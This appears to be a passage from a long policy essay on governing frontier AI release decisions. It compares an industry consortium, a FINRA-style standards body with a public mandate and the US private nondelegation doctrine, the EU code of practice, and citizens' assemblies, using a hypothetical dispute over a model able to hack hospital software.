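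Companies should not control when they must hand over release decisions to governments. If they promised to step aside when governments were "ready", they would be judging the competence of their own successor. They would also influence that competence considerably, because they employ many of the experts and hold most of the evidence. It would be better to require the handover on the day a public agency receives legal power to review releases. Until then, the companies should share their tests, results and decision records with the agency's likely staff as they go along, so that inexperience does not become a reason for further delay.

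Finally, the members would have to refrain from lobbying against their replacement. A company that claims to decide only because no public body can should not try to prevent one from becoming able to. The companies could promise not to oppose public review of releases in principle and not to cite the consortium as a reason to do without it. They could also publish what they and their trade associations tell legislators about public review. A complete ban on lobbying would go too far, since a particular bill may be badly written and the companies know things that legislators need to hear.

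Amodei's public position is better than this minimum in some respects. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to serve mainly as a floor that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Anthropic has promised to spend substantial money supporting its own proposal on testing frontier models. A company that pays to promote a law it drafted is at least trying to create a public replacement for private decision-making, though its competitors have good reason to read the details carefully.

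The existing arrangements promise much less. In the September accord, the president and the companies wrote only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their steps into law. The published accounts of SAFA mention no expiry date, no duty to hand decisions over to governments and no limits on lobbying. Its founders could still add all three to the membership terms before it opens.

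## Would a public mandate supply the missing authority?

SAFA's membership terms, whatever its founders write into them, will be promises between companies. They give nobody outside the group a reason to accept its decisions. With a public mandate, an elected legislature would decide that the body should exist, set its powers and choose the agency that supervises it. Most proposals for AI use FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, as their model.

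### How FINRA works

FINRA's authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, in which Congress let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

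The SEC interfered little at first. William O. Douglas, who chaired it in the 1930s, wanted the stock exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". An August 2026 article from the Cato Institute recounts that self-regulation fell short of what the market needed, and that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over private rules and discipline. A new FINRA rule now normally goes through four steps:

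1. FINRA's staff draft the rule and its board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.
3. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws, and otherwise rejects it.
4. The SEC can later delete the rule, change it or add one of its own.

Public officials also have the final say over punishment. A FINRA panel hears the case against a firm, which can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty that it finds excessive, but it can't increase one. It can also censure FINRA, withdraw its registration, or remove an officer who without good reason fails to enforce the rules.

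Member firms pay for all this through compulsory fees. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

Critics still think FINRA goes easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, since it works for law firms in securities disputes, but it's hard to see how strict enforcement would have led to no labels at all.

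### The missing eighths

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, had a much worse failure in the 1990s. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Prices at the time moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote ends in an even eighth, the spread can't be smaller than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz doubted that so many competing dealers would avoid half the available prices by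 chance.

Newspapers reported the study in May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began quoting odd eighths almost at once, and the spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers. The SEC concluded that the dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had failed to enforce its own rules against them. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry.

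The SEC had held its stronger powers for almost twenty years by then, so a mandate does not prevent capture. The mandate did help afterwards, because a public agency could make NASD reorganise, whereas nobody could force the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to do so. But the SEC acted after two outsiders had found the pattern in recorded prices. To check whether an AI standards body favoured its largest members, outsiders would need similar records of test results and waiting times, and a law creating the body would have to require them.

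### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a federally overseen standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. AI companies would mostly fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmarks used to classify a model as "frontier-class". Models that fall below them, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

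At first, developers would voluntarily submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on security matters. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

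The power to order a slowdown is broad, but Hassabis covers it in a single clause. He does not say who would use it, by what criteria, or how anyone could appeal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear plan for making the system compulsory. Hassabis sets no date for his condition that the tests be "effective and robust", and does not say who would decide whether it had been met.

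Hassabis's proposed body was popular with the companies it would regulate. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and that both Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts it with Amodei's firmer plan for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

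### What became of the Treasury plan

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, and that it was now with the White House chief of staff (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The plan would create a regulator that answers to the SEC. It was partly a response to companies' complaints about improvised federal intervention. Export controls had forced Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request.

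According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. The report mentions no such role for hospitals, patients or unions. It was also unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what exactly the SEC would do.

The SEC is an odd choice for this job. Thomas grants that it has unmatched experience supervising private regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre. The plan may have changed by September, when Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, described the proposed body as reporting to a Treasury official.

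The White House's draft order for such a body stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Eleven days later he ruled out making Bessent his AI czar (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). When the White House presented its voluntary accord at the end of the month, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

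Even a signed order would have carried much less authority than FINRA's mandate. Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until it does, he thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can shield such agreements from antitrust suits. He also thinks agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the resulting standards. This would give the companies the antitrust protection they want, with a public official's sponsorship but without a vote in Congress.

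### Who should pay, and who should write the tests?

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept the FINRA model in principle but argue that its design matters more. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. Like Cohere's Gomez, they cite credit-rating agencies as a warning, in their case against letting AI companies fund their own evaluators. FINRA guards against this with a majority of public governors on its board, but the three writers warn that those governors' interests can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

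They therefore want to divide the work and the money:

- Neutral funders would pay for the safety specifications.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, for instance by combining the research organisation RAND's security expertise with a civil-liberties group's knowledge of rights.

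A single multi-year agreement would cover a developer's funding and the access it gives to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues also propose that the body certify a company's continuing monitoring, because testing one model provides little evidence about the next version. They would settle in advance which findings become public, which go only to the laboratory and which stay classified, since secrecy tends to spread when its limits are undefined.

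Neutral money on that scale would be hard to find. Thomas suggests a levy on the companies that rent out computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest of these and also develop AI models, so the levy would not satisfy Nguyen and his co-authors. The levy would still be better than voluntary contributions, because a company could not stop paying after a decision it disliked.

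Expertise is harder to separate from the industry than money is. Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, and wants member companies to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. He admits that Congress could let an ordinary agency pay such salaries and collect its own fees, but thinks it never will. Much of his case for a private body therefore depends on Congress being unwilling to create such an agency.

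Gadinis would keep the standard-setter further from both the companies and the White House, citing accounting as his example. In 1973 the profession founded an international standards committee, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. From 2001 the members worked full-time, gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew their pay from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the international standards.

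Independent auditors would check AI laboratories against a standard written in this way. The model is attractive because no single president could control the board. But a government had to force the club to reform, and the standards bind companies only where public authorities require them. In the United States, for example, NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that the SEC recognises a domestic body's accounting standards under criteria set by law. An independent board could therefore write the standards for AI models, but a public body would still have to decide what happens to a model that fails them.

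Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026), published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight. He worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His division of labour fits the frontier threshold well. An industry body could measure what a model can do, while a public body could decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas, who is much friendlier to self-regulation, also gives that decision to the public supervisor.

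### How much power may Congress give away?

A law that simply made Alder and Birch's vote binding on Cedar would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power over some businesses to private competitors with opposing interests. Four years later the Court upheld a revised law, under which the industry proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

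These two cases are the basis of the private nondelegation doctrine. Under it, private parties may help regulate others if they remain subordinate to public officials, but Congress may not give them the final decision.

The doctrine now limits FINRA too. FINRA had accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage, of charging customers unreasonable fees, and a panel ordered its expulsion. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA began a second, faster case to expel it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not use the fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The decision was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers intact. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

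In 2020 Congress authorised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and Congress quickly gave it that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making system but rejected the authority's enforcement power. Two other appeals courts have upheld the law.

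In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the lower courts to reconsider. It had just upheld a telephone and internet subsidy in which a private administrator works under a federal commission. That ruling suggests that a private body may help the government if it is really supervised, but it did not settle how far such a body may investigate and punish on its own. In August 2026 the Cato article still cited the horse-racing litigation as a sign of the objections an AI body would face.

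Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines what this means for AI in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He takes seriously the arguments for delegation, which are that the government knows less than the laboratories, that its procedures are slow or arbitrary, and that other countries may trust an independent body more than one run by Washington. But he considers the case incomplete because audited self-regulation has a long history of failures and constitutional problems.

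According to the Cato Institute article, a private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would need close government supervision to be lawful. But supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The article therefore recommends dividing the work among several specialised private bodies. One that tested for biological dangers might answer to the health department, and one that tested for cyberattack risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency. These bodies could write tests and audit laboratories, but a federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or review it quickly and independently before it took effect.

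Assigning each danger to a different agency seems sensible for a capability such as breaking into hospital software, but less so for a general slowdown, which no single agency's field covers. Developers could also look for the most lenient evaluator, as the article concedes, so the agencies would need a common minimum standard.

Requiring public control also exposes the system to politics. The nondelegation doctrine requires that officials have the last word, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis reads the ruling as covering every agency except the Federal Reserve, so whoever supervised the AI body would answer to the White House.

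Thomas would protect the private board by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years and allowing only the board itself to remove them. The supervisor could change rules only on subjects listed in the law, and would have to give reasons that a court could review. These limits would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company. But they would also prevent voters from replacing the board by electing a different president. Voters would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

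Some people think such protection makes private regulators worse. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a call to abolish them as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The newspaper's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites this argument but concludes that such a body may suit AI, because frontier models change faster than federal rule-making can. The speed of change is a reasonable argument for letting private experts update the tests, but an agency can apply an existing test to a model fairly quickly.

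### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has tried a different division between industry and government. The AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to fulfil these duties. Independent experts led the drafting under the European Commission's AI Office, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and found it adequate a few weeks later.

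Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. From August 2026, the Commission is due to have the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

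The EU's arrangement has two features that a SAFA standard would lack. It avoids the problem in *Carter Coal*, because no company votes on a competitor's model and only a public authority can impose a penalty, and it gives an elected parliament a part in setting the basic duties.

Companies still had a lot of influence over the content. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access. Under the safety chapter, each company also proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable and justifies that level to the AI Office. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about a release, although a public official can now challenge it.

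### Cedar's model under a public mandate

Suppose Congress had created an AI standards authority a year before Cedar finished its model. The law requires every frontier developer selling in the United States to obey the authority's rules. With its supervisor's approval, the authority has already banned the general release of any model that can break into typical hospital software until hospitals have had time to repair it. The authority's own staff test Cedar's model, and it fails. A panel that includes no AI company employees then decides what to do.

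Alder and Birch no longer decide whether a competitor can release its product. The panel's power comes from a law that applies to all developers, including those that never agreed to it. Cedar can appeal to the supervisor and then to a court. If the authority keeps making bad decisions, the supervisor can overrule it, and voters can elect a Congress that changes its powers or abolishes it. So a mandate can supply authorisation, appeal and a way to remove those in charge, the three things the companies' contract most obviously lacked.

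The law could also make the delay more effective. Cedar had put the chance of preventing an attack at 0.1%, because it expected an outsider to publish a similar model within a month. If the outsider is American, the law binds it too, and the chance rises towards the 2% that Alder and Birch assumed. At 2%, the six-month ban does more good than harm. If the outsider is abroad and publishes the model's weights, the ban achieves much less. Thomas would forbid American companies to host an unapproved foreign model, but he accepts that blocking won't stop a determined user, which presumably includes a criminal attacking hospitals.

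The appeal is only useful if it is quick. If the model stays off the market during a two-month appeal, slower research costs the public $1 billion. If Cedar may release it during the appeal, the supervisor's decision could come too late to prevent the attack. The law would have to choose one of these defaults, and on Alder and Birch's figures it should keep the model off the market. The supervisor might then order the limited release to researchers and hospital security teams, which had the higher net gain.

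FINRA's appeals system is designed for the firms it punishes, so copying it would leave out other people. Cedar could challenge a ban, but there might be no way to appeal for a hospital that thought the authority had approved a model too early, or for a patient who wanted the drug research sooner. Congress could give hospitals and patients' associations a right to appeal, but it would have to do so explicitly in the law.

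The authority would still depend on the industry. Its best engineers would probably have worked for Alder, Birch or Cedar and might want to return. Cedar would know more about its own model than the people testing it. Compulsory fees and a public majority on the panel would reduce the companies' influence, but the Nasdaq dealers kept considerable influence over NASD under a law with similar aims.

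Politics could also affect the result. A president who disliked Cedar could press the supervisor to reject its appeal, or to approve a rule that only Cedar's model would fail. Published reasons and court review would give Cedar some protection, but less if an official pressed Cedar privately and it gave in to avoid worse treatment later.

A mandate from Congress does least for people in other countries. The panel's decision would probably determine when patients in Portugal and Ghana benefited from the new drug, and whether attackers could use the model against hospitals there, but those patients don't vote for Congress. Thomas replies that foreign companies routinely follow American rules they had no vote on. That is fair to companies that choose to sell in the United States, but the patients made no such choice. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which might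 give Portugal a voice, but Ghana would have to rely on the countries with seats to consider its hospitals too.

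## Could citizens take part in the decisions directly?

A worldwide lottery could pick the people who decide, which is roughly how a citizens' assembly works. Organisers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and education, and give its members time to question experts, argue and write recommendations. If seats in a world assembly of 200 matched national populations, about 36 members would be Indian, 34 Chinese, 8 American and probably one Ghanaian. Portugal would have about a one in four chance of a seat.

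### An assembly to reassure rivals

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang think the companies and governments racing to build AI are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Each could instead catch a hare alone, a worse but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare.

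Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers gains 4 points if they all wait, 3 if it races, whatever the others do, and nothing if it waits while another races. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance that all four others wait is above 75%. If they decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to wait. Moderate trust is therefore not enough, even though all five want to slow down.

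Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need verification and a witness every side trusts. The embedded evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival has little reason to be reassured. An assembly could set the thresholds instead, although it would still depend on evaluators for the facts.

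The argument works only if the companies prefer a shared slowdown to racing while the others wait. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a credible witness would make it more tempting, because each company would know that its rivals were waiting, and the companies would then need penalties. Independence from governments is also hard to achieve worldwide, because the organisers could hardly recruit 34 people in China without Beijing's permission, and those members would have to go home afterwards.

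### How could the result bind anyone?

Landemore had published a separate plan in August. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants a global constitution for AI, written in three stages:

1. AI models consult enormous numbers of people online and produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a final global assembly, which can approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

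No court could enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which states damage their reputations by ignoring. She adds that anyone who refuses to take part might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. Such pressure may work slowly on broad principles, but it would do little about Cedar's model, because a six-month ban and a limited release would probably both be consistent with anything most of humanity could agree to.

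Companies could make more binding commitments. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests a council of experts and members of the public, with a seat on a company's board or a contract like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board. It also describes a "golden share", which lets an outside organisation stop a company that violates its mission in specified ways. In a consortium, every member would need to give the same council the same power. Otherwise, a company that disliked the council's decisions could rely on weaker terms in its own contract.

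### The Democracy Levels

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) present a scale for how much of a decision passes from a company, or any other authority that decides alone, to a democratic process. They based it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their main example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, but the scale also fits the vote on Cedar's model.

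| Level | Who decides about Cedar's model |
|---|---|
| L0 | The companies alone |
| L1 | The companies, after citizens have given advice on a question the companies chose |
| L2 | Citizens, unless the companies amend or veto the decision by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Citizens, with no veto, as long as the decision is feasible and within their remit |
| L4 | As L3, and the process starts automatically, for instance when a model passes a hacking test |
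| L5 | As L4, and citizens also control when and how such processes take place |

Companies' release decisions are at L0 today. Ovadya and colleagues mention release decisions only in a hypothetical example, where a company puts its releases at L2 and the rules for its models' behaviour at L4. A consortium at L2 would have to decide who holds the veto. If any single member can use it, Cedar can overturn every ban on its own model. Requiring a majority would still let Alder and Birch overturn a citizens' ban by allowing Cedar to go ahead.

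The level measures only how much power the citizens have. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally commit itself to the result. Without these qualities, a high level can be dangerous because it binds the company to a poorly made decision. A binding assembly of Americans would also give patients in Ghana no more say than a law passed by Congress does.

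### What the companies have tried

The large AI companies have run several experiments with public participation. Most of the figures in the table come from Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Programme | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Opinions for Meta to consider |
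| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one clause in a public model |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public views | Prototypes |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity, data retention | Opinions for Meta to consider |

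None of them asked the public whether to release a model. Anthropic's experiment had the clearest effect. Participants proposed principles and evaluated one another's, and researchers merged the duplicates and trained a model on the resulting principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, which is evidence that public input can improve a model, at least by this measure. But Anthropic decided what to do with the result, so the experiment was at L1.

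The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, criticises the quality of this input. One contribution was "AI should be more convenient". The institute says participants made such statements because the organisers explained too little about the task and about how language models work. It also objects that the principles affected only part of the training, and that OpenAI's programme was advisory and had no connection to the company's release decisions.

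In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The users described how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but they did not discuss their answers with one another. Landemore points out that a small internal team at Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself.

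### A constitution that developers must use

Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* proposes that citizens, rather than companies, write an AI constitution through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Every frontier model operating in their jurisdiction would have to be trained on it. The plan also includes AI courts and a system for checking compliance. Abiri hopes this would ground the rules in a real political community, which he thinks company-written rules lack. He calls the plan a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that training a model on written principles works as well as developers claim.

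A constitution that developers could not veto would be at L3 or higher on the Democracy Levels, and law would make it binding. But it would mainly govern how a model behaves. It could require Cedar's model to refuse to break into hospital software, but it would not settle whether Cedar may release the model if a user can get around the refusal. Citizens could address this by adding a release rule, such as a maximum success rate for outside testers who try to make the model attack a hospital.

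Abiri's constitution would belong to one jurisdiction, whereas Landemore wants one for the world. It is clearer which public a national constitution represents, and there are courts to enforce it. But a developer would have to follow several at once, and companies might prefer not to sell in a small country that wrote a demanding one.

### Cambridge's review board

Lay people have judged a feared technology before, and their conclusions became law. In 1976, the year after the scientists' meeting at Asilomar, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on such experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

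The city manager appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil. The board spent roughly a hundred hours on the subject and heard scientists from both sides, at one point in a mock trial. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city committee to oversee it. The council wrote the recommendations into law in February.

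The Cambridge board is good evidence that ordinary people can understand a technical dispute if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree. It is weaker evidence that they can judge the risk correctly, because the experiments proved safe and a careless board that approved them would also have been right. The board also had federal guidelines to build on, while a panel judging Cedar's model might have none.

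The Cambridge board got its authority from an elected council, which could have rejected the board's advice and which voters could replace. The board's members were not chosen by lot.

### Setting the criteria before there is a model

Cambridge took about seven months to get from the first pause to the law. At that speed, citizens would still be deliberating about Cedar's model when the six-month ban ended. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose. That is a reasonable answer for someone who already wants a slower pace, but for a patient waiting on a drug, the delay while the assembly meets has the same effect as a decision against release.

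The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by dividing the work. Citizens would decide in advance what society values, how much risk it accepts, and what limits officials must act within during an emergency. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would respond to them. Afterwards, citizens would review whether everyone had kept to the limits.

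Criteria set in advance can decide a case. By Alder and Birch's own figures, a limited release of Cedar's model did slightly better than a complete ban. An assembly that had never heard of Cedar could change the answer by deciding how to weigh the two kinds of harm:

| The assembly's decision | Net gain of a complete ban | Net gain of a limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Use the companies' figures | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |
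| Count damage from an attack double, because it would be a catastrophe | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| Count the benefits lost through delay three times over, because the companies undervalued patients | –$3 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the citizens chose to count a catastrophe double, Alder and Birch would have the justification for a complete ban that their public record lacked. Neither engineers nor citizens have special skill at this kind of weighing, but a representative group of citizens at least includes people who may need the hospital and people who may need the drug. The companies also disagree about how likely the delay is to prevent an attack. The assembly's weights would not help with that, so specialists would still have to judge it.

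Secrets are also easier to keep at this stage. The citizens could decide how much risk to hospitals is acceptable without learning which products have flaws. A ruling on Cedar's model might require some of that information, and every additional person who has it could leak it. A few former assembly members could get security clearance and sit on the appeals panel, which would have to rule within days. They could check whether the specialists had applied the public's criteria.

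However, criteria go out of date. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treats air pollution as urgent and climate change as a distant problem. People might have cited its conclusions for decades. An AI assembly would probably need to meet every year, and sooner if a model showed a dangerous ability that the criteria did not cover.

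### Who pays and who asks the question

A company that sponsors an assembly can influence it without interfering in the vote, by choosing the question, the experts and the date. The Odyssean Institute complains that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically. If the consortium asked an assembly "How long should we delay dangerous models?", the assembly could not easily answer that the companies should not be deciding.

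Landemore's August plan has this problem too, because it relies on the companies' chatbots to reach people quickly. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing a comparison by The Economist of 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A company's model could unintentionally distort the views of a billion people when summarising them. In the later stages of her plan, people take charge of the arguments again, and she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not own it.

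Ovadya and colleagues describe specialist organisations that run such processes for others, roughly as vendors supply election systems. Using them puts some distance between the companies and the process, but these organisations want to be hired again. It would be safer for a public body to set the question and choose the organiser, with several years' funding paid in advance.

Governments can also ignore the citizens' assemblies they sponsor. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up a climate convention of 150 French citizens chosen by lot and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected three outright, and parliament weakened others. Macron risked losing votes over this, whereas Alder's executives could ignore an assembly without losing their jobs.

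Even a fully independent assembly excludes nearly everyone. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside such an assembly have to defer blindly to members they did not choose and cannot remove. Supporters can answer that everyone had an equal chance of selection and that the members have no election to win. This makes the members fairer judges than competing companies, but it does not explain why their decision should bind a patient who disagrees with it. If an elected legislature adopted the criteria, that would partly explain why they should be binding, at least for its own citizens.

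Some critics would put the effort elsewhere. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted by the Odyssean Institute, thinks participation uses up a lot of resources and would rather make government agencies more democratic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for paying more attention to enduring publics than to small groups that meet for a limited time. A patients' association, for instance, will still exist when the next model arrives, and its members can remember what the companies promised about the last one.

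### Whom does the public want to decide?

Polls show more agreement about the pace of AI than about who should set it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. The share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, but each poll worded its question differently. Saying that AI is moving too fast does not mean agreeing to let Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose the right speed.

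Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has also surged, but he considers it an open question which body the public wants as the regulator, and he doubts that polling can settle it. The answer may depend heavily on the options a pollster offers, and few people have had to compare a standards body with a federal agency or an assembly chosen by lot.

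In a 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted various authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share who trusted the European Union was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans were divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. Trusting an authority to regulate well is different from wanting it to decide, and Pew did not ask about AI companies or citizens' assemblies. But the figures suggest that a mandate from the US government would struggle to win acceptance abroad, where most of the people affected by a release decision live.
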